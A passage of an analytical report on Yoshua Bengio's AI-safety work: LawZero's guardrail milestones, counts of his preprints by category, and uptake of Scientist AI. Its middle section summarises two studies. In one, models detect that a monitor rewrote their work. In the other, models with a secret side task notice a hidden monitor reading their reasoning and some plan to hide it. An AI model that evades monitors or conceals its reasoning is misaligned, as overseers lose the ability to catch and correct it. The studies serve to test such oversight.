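The first guardrails built by the cheaper route would lack the mathematical guarantees, though. An existing model may already have unwanted goals, and nobody knows how reliably further training would remove them. LawZero also needs companies to keep releasing strong models that others can modify. In 2023 Bengio asked the Senate to restrict the most advanced models to licence holders, so LawZero would need a licence to use them under his proposal.

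The reply is weaker on timing. LawZero could finish a guardrail by 2027 and still have no effect if the leading developers do not install it. A guardrail slows down the agent and costs money to run, because it makes at least two estimates for every action. Insurers could push developers to install one by refusing to cover agents without it, and Patriquin reports that major insurers have already balked at covering losses from AI. A legal requirement would be more reliable. Without either, a company in a close race has a reason to use its own cheaper monitor, even if LawZero's is better.

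### What would count as success or failure

LawZero's plan for 2027 provides the first real test, but that test could be easy to pass if LawZero designs the demonstration itself. Later milestones would be harder to meet and more informative.

| Milestone | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First guardrail, 2027 | Outside testers find it better than existing monitors on current agents | It slips past 2027 or works only on simple examples |
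| Growth in scale | Errors on safety questions shrink as models get larger | Errors level off, or dangerous ones become more common |
| Model trained from scratch | It is about as capable as ordinary models of the same size | It needs reinforcement learning to catch up |
| Adoption | A frontier developer lets it block its own agents' actions | Only researchers and small companies use it |
| Funding and independence | Payments arrive and more democracies join | A funder withdraws or demands priority access |

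The first comparison has to count false alarms, because a guardrail can stop every dangerous action by blocking everything. If an existing monitor catches 90 of 100 dangerous actions while blocking 5 per cent of harmless ones, LawZero's guardrail would have to catch clearly more than 90 while blocking the same 5 per cent. The test should also include agents that try to fool the guardrail, since an agent that cheats on its tasks may do that too.

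The third milestone matters most for Bengio's theory. If a Predictor trained from scratch were much less capable than an ordinary model of the same size, companies would have to give up performance to get the guarantees, and few would do so voluntarily. LawZero could still produce a useful monitor, but it would compete with the AI companies' own monitoring teams.

Adoption by Cohere would bring in revenue and show that the method works outside the laboratory. But it would do little about the danger that led Bengio to found LawZero, which comes mainly from the most capable systems. To reduce that danger, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have to let the guardrail stop their agents, including agents they are still testing, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

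## How his output divides

Most of the research papers Bengio has co-authored since his turn to AI risk are still about ordinary machine learning, and only about one in six concerns AI risk. His work on AI risk includes more items of scientific assessment than of technical research or advocacy, which rank second and third, but this order depends on how the items are counted. Measured by money, LawZero is larger than everything else.

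### How the count works

The counts in this section come mainly from dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. They include only preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. This avoids counting a paper twice when a journal or conference later publishes it. The counts run from April 2023, just after Bengio signed the pause letter, to October 2025, the month of his last preprint in dblp. The baseline is 2019 to 2022.

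A preprint counts as work on AI risk if its title concerns the dangers or progress of advanced AI, or ways to test, control or govern it. The word "align" in a title is not enough, since *AlignVLM* is about connecting images with language.

Each item on AI risk then goes into one of four categories:

- **Technical research** offers new theory, methods or experiments.
- **Scientific assessment** gathers and weighs existing evidence. Surveys, lists of open problems and studies of policy options also go here.
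- **Advocacy** asks for a decision or argues that people should take the danger seriously.
- **Institution-building** creates or runs organisations and official processes.

Most of Bengio's advocacy and institution-building does not appear in his preprints, so a second count adds his blog posts. A public relay of his blog feed has ten posts from June 2023 to June 2025, and he published three others in April and May 2023. The count excludes two of these thirteen posts because they present papers it already includes. It also includes the EU code of practice, which appears in neither source, as one item.

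### Most of his papers are still ordinary machine learning

| Period | All preprints | Other subjects | AI risk | Share on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61 | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| 2020 | 54 | 53 | 1 | 2% |
| 2021 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 0% |
| January–March 2023 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| April–December 2023 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 6% |
| 2024 | 44 | 35 | 9 | 20% |
| January–October 2025 | 40 | 31 | 9 | 23% |

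The only baseline paper on AI risk is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Bengio wrote with dozens of co-authors. Two more papers from those years deal with ethics and social norms, but even counting them, the baseline would be 3 papers out of 206. After the turn, 21 of his 132 papers are on AI risk, or 16 per cent.

The other 111 papers cover subjects such as battery materials, finding trees in drone photographs, and detecting brain injury in newborns from their cries. Bengio wrote about 51 papers a year on subjects other than AI risk in the baseline period. In 2025 the rate was about 37 a year, roughly a quarter lower. Some of that fall could be chance, since he had only 33 preprints of any kind in 2021.

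The many machine-learning papers that carry Bengio's name show what his research group produces, but they are weak evidence of how he spends his own time. A professor's name appears on the work of students and collaborators, and projects that began before 2023 took time to finish. Mila still lists doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers under his supervision. His profile there lists 14 research topics, from causality to molecular modelling, but not AI safety.

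Some of the machine-learning papers could also count as groundwork for safety. GFlowNets, the training method in his early plans for Scientist AI, appear in the titles of 23 of the 111. Counting all 23 would be too generous, because many use the method to design molecules or crystals, and the 2026 version of Scientist AI can work without it. Including them all would double the share on AI risk to 33 per cent.

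For 2026 there is only a sample of twelve recent papers on Bengio's Mila profile, and four of them are about AI safety. One is the July 2026 argument about the Predictor, and another is the second edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. The other two are experiments on existing models, and neither depends on Scientist AI.

*CIAware-Bench* tests whether a model can detect that a safety system has rewritten part of its work. Developers may use a trusted model to replace a suspicious step taken by an untrusted model. If the untrusted model detects the change, it could learn what the safety system looks for and avoid it. The researchers tested eleven leading models on four kinds of task, including essays and programming. The best accuracy under the standard settings was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but most results were low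 to moderate. Models detected changes more easily when a model from another company had made them.

In *Noticing the Watcher*, the researchers gave models a main task and a secret side task, and told them their reasoning was private. A hidden monitor actually read it and stopped the attempt whenever the reasoning looked suspicious. The most capable models became confident that something was watching in up to 19 per cent of attempts. A few intended to stop writing about the side task, but all of them discussed it openly in the next attempt.

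Other safety researchers can use the results of these two papers even if Scientist AI fails. The papers also bring the share of the sample that is on AI safety to a third, higher than in any year of the main count. But a sample of twelve papers from a longer list is too small to establish a trend.

### From advocacy in 2023 to assessment in 2025

Adding the blog posts and the EU code gives 33 items on AI risk since April 2023.

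| Period | Technical research | Assessment | Advocacy | Institution-building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| April–December 2023 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 2024 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| January–October 2025 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Total since April 2023 | 10 (30%) | 12 (36%) | 8 (24%) | 3 (9%) | 33 |

Advocacy was the largest category in 2023, technical research in 2024 and assessment in 2025. This order makes sense, since he first had to explain why he was worried and then looked for something to do about it. The count shows no advocacy in 2025, but that is misleading because it includes no blog posts after June, and he supported the ban on superintelligence in October.

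The baseline row leaves out his campaigns on weapons and discrimination, which were about people misusing AI. It also leaves out his blog posts from that period. Bengio wrote seven posts in the three years before 2023, on subjects including GFlowNets, a COVID-19 app and the organisation of scientific conferences. Two, both from 2021, were about climate change and the incentives behind it. Another discussed alarming and exciting headlines about AI, and might count as a second baseline item. He published seven more posts in the last nine months of 2023, all about AI risk or what to do about it.

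The sources also omit some items from after the turn. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists a September 2025 paper on the risks of openly released models that is not among dblp's preprints. The paper identifies 16 unsolved technical problems, so it would count as assessment. Dblp also lists two journal articles, without preprints, in favour of rules on detecting AI-generated content. The count includes no paper or blog post from three campaigns Bengio joined in the period: the Statement on AI Risk, the letter for SB 1047 and the superintelligence statement. With all six additions, advocacy would rise to 13 of 39 items, the same as assessment, and technical research would have 10.

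The biggest weakness of a count like this is that it gives every item the same weight. Signing a one-sentence statement takes minutes, while each full edition of the Safety Report took around a hundred experts many months.

### Four cases that could go elsewhere

The International AI Safety Report accounts for three items: the interim edition, the first full edition and the first Key Update. They count as assessment because they review evidence and make no recommendations. But other people lead the writing, while Bengio runs an official process with experts from some 30 countries, which fits institution-building at least as well. Counting one project three times also seems odd. If it counted once, assessment and technical research would tie at 10 items each out of 31.

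The *Science* article, listed here by its 2023 preprint, counts as advocacy because it contains recommendations for governments and companies. It could equally be called assessment, since it reviews evidence about AI progress and passed peer review.

The February 2025 paper is half an argument that AI agents are dangerous and half a research plan for Scientist AI. It counts as technical research because the plan was new, although the paper contained no experiments. A reader who thinks a plan is not yet a result would classify the paper as advocacy.

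The EU code falls under institution-building because Bengio chaired part of an official drafting process. His group dealt with technical measures, so the code could go under technical research, but the drafters turned existing knowledge into rules and produced no new theory or experiments.

| Change to the rules | Technical research | Assessment | Advocacy | Institution-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
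| None | 30% | 36% | 24% | 9% |
| Safety Report to institution-building | 30% | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| *Science* article to assessment | 30% | 39% | 21% | 9% |
| February 2025 paper to advocacy | 27% | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| EU code to technical research | 33% | 36% | 24% | 6% |
| All four changes | 30% | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| Only research agendas to technical research | 48% | 18% | 24% | 9% |

Only the Safety Report makes much difference among the four, because it counts as three items. The last row has a larger effect. Six of the papers under assessment set out technical problems or proposals, such as how to evaluate models for extreme risks or how to monitor a model's chain of thought, and many researchers would call them technical. Counting them that way would raise technical research to almost half.

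But Bengio's part in most of those papers was probably small. He is one of 41 authors of the paper on monitoring, for example, and one of 21 on evaluation. The original count is more informative if it includes only blog posts and papers that list him first, which leaves 18 items:

- 8 of advocacy (44%)
- 4 of technical research (22%)
- 4 of assessment (22%)
- 2 of institution-building (11%)

Advocacy is clearly the largest category by this measure. The four technical items are the 2024 paper on bounding harm, the February 2025 plan and two blog posts about Scientist AI.

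Being listed first is an imperfect sign that an author led the work. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* lists its first eight authors alphabetically, so Bengio comes first because of his surname. In machine learning the senior researcher often comes last, as he does in a four-author paper on making safety training more principled. He also co-wrote five other technical or policy papers with at most eleven authors each, where his contribution could have been substantial. The remaining eight of the 21 preprints have at least 17 authors each and do not list him first.

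### Time, money and citations

Bengio describes technical research as his main activity. In an April 2026 podcast interview, he said that apart from policy questions, he was spending "basically all the time" on how to build Scientist AI and demonstrate its honesty (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). He also said that explaining the risks of AI more broadly took up a large part of his time. He gave no hours or percentages, so his remarks show only that both activities were large.

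A count of papers can miss how much work Bengio put into each one. He said he had worked for about eight months on turning his intuitions about Scientist AI into mathematics. That effort led mainly to one paper, published in July 2026, which counts the same as a survey on which he was the twenty-sixth author. But he said this in an interview about Scientist AI while LawZero was recruiting, so he may have had reason to emphasize that work. His remarks about his time also leave out chairing the Safety Report, whose second full edition had come out two months before the interview.

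Measured by money, LawZero is by far the largest part of his output, mainly because of the C$300 million that Canada and Germany may pay. Raising that money is institution-building, but the money could also be classified as technical research, because LawZero would spend much of it on researchers and computers.

Measuring his output by money also overstates the expensive activities. An open letter costs almost nothing, and Britain provides most of the Safety Report's staff without the money passing through Bengio. LawZero's large funding shows that its funders expect results, but most of that money has yet to produce any. Bengio's ambitions would require still more, since 80,000 Hours puts the cost of a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models in the billions.

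Citation counts are weighted towards his work from before the turn. AnswerThis, a company that sells research software, credits him with 479,505 citations, less than half the Google Scholar figure. His five most cited works, all from 2017 or earlier, account for about 40 per cent of that total. A single 2015 review of deep learning has more than 75,000. His scientific fame thus rests on deep learning, and papers from 2024 or 2025 have had little time to accumulate citations. Citation counts also reflect little of his advocacy, because officials who act on a letter or a speech seldom publish papers that cite it.

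Peer review is a quicker but limited check on the technical work. Four of the eight preprints classed as technical safety research had appeared at major conferences by the end of 2025, according to dblp. They are the paper on bounding harm, one on limiting reinforcement learning, and two on attacking language models or training software to detect harmful requests. Acceptance means that reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough to publish, but not that anyone has used it.

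### Who has taken up his technical ideas

The evidence of uptake is weakest at the companies that build the most capable models. In April 2026, Wiblin asked Bengio why these companies were not investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable than current systems. Bengio replied that he did not think they really understood what he was doing, and acknowledged that he had not yet published the mathematics.

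His second reason, drawn from conversations with people inside the companies, was that competition is so fierce that they focus entirely on small improvements to their current methods. They could afford a different approach, but it would take staff and new code as well as money. Wiblin added that a leading company that moved 20 per cent of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main rival if the idea failed. A company already behind might be more willing to gamble, because success could put it in the lead. Bengio found this plausible, but the two did not identify a likely candidate.

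These explanations are reasonable, but they would also apply to a bad idea. A company that ignores a proposal may be too busy to study it, or may have studied it and found it unpromising. The general design had been public since February 2025, but the mathematics appeared three months after the interview, so the companies' response since July is a fairer test of the full proposal.

Researchers elsewhere have shown some interest. *Latent Coherence* tests ordinary models for a kind of consistency that Bengio wants in the Predictor, which is a much smaller step than adopting the design. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme went further and set out to build a gatekeeper, but later changed direction. Its director, Dalrymple, was the first author of the framework behind the programme, so Bengio cannot take sole credit for the framework's influence.

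The clearest evidence that others are adopting Scientist AI would be another laboratory training a Predictor, or a company testing one as a guardrail on its own agents. Co-authorship is weaker evidence. Bengio co-wrote the paper on monitoring chains of thought with many of the best-known safety researchers, for example, but the idea did not come from Scientist AI and the authors are listed mostly in alphabetical order.

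### How others judge the balance

80,000 Hours emphasizes Bengio's technical work most. It introduces him as someone who believes he has found a way to make AI honest, and in its summary it presents policy as a necessary addition. If critics are right that the method may fail in practice or arrive too late, counting his outputs overstates the value of the technical work.

Other critics object to the subject of his advocacy. Luccioni's objection about priorities would apply to almost all his work on AI risk, so replacing speeches with mathematics would not improve the balance by that standard. His papers on climate and medicine might, and he has continued to publish them, though in smaller numbers.

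In the April interview, Bengio said that a small group using AI to gain lasting power was probably more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a technical way to avoid losing control. Scientist AI does not address the danger of concentrated power. For that, he proposes international agreements, a coalition of countries that share control, and research on how rivals could verify that each was keeping its promises.

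That seems to call for more policy work, yet the largest sum he has raised is for Scientist AI. The difference is reasonable, since training models costs far more than drafting a treaty and few people could lead the technical work as well as he can. His confidence that loss of control is avoidable also depends on someone finishing the system. Still, only a handful of the 33 items counted deal mainly with international institutions or cooperation between rivals. Bengio is not the first author of either *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which has 11 authors, or a 2025 paper on technical cooperation between geopolitical rivals, which has 22.
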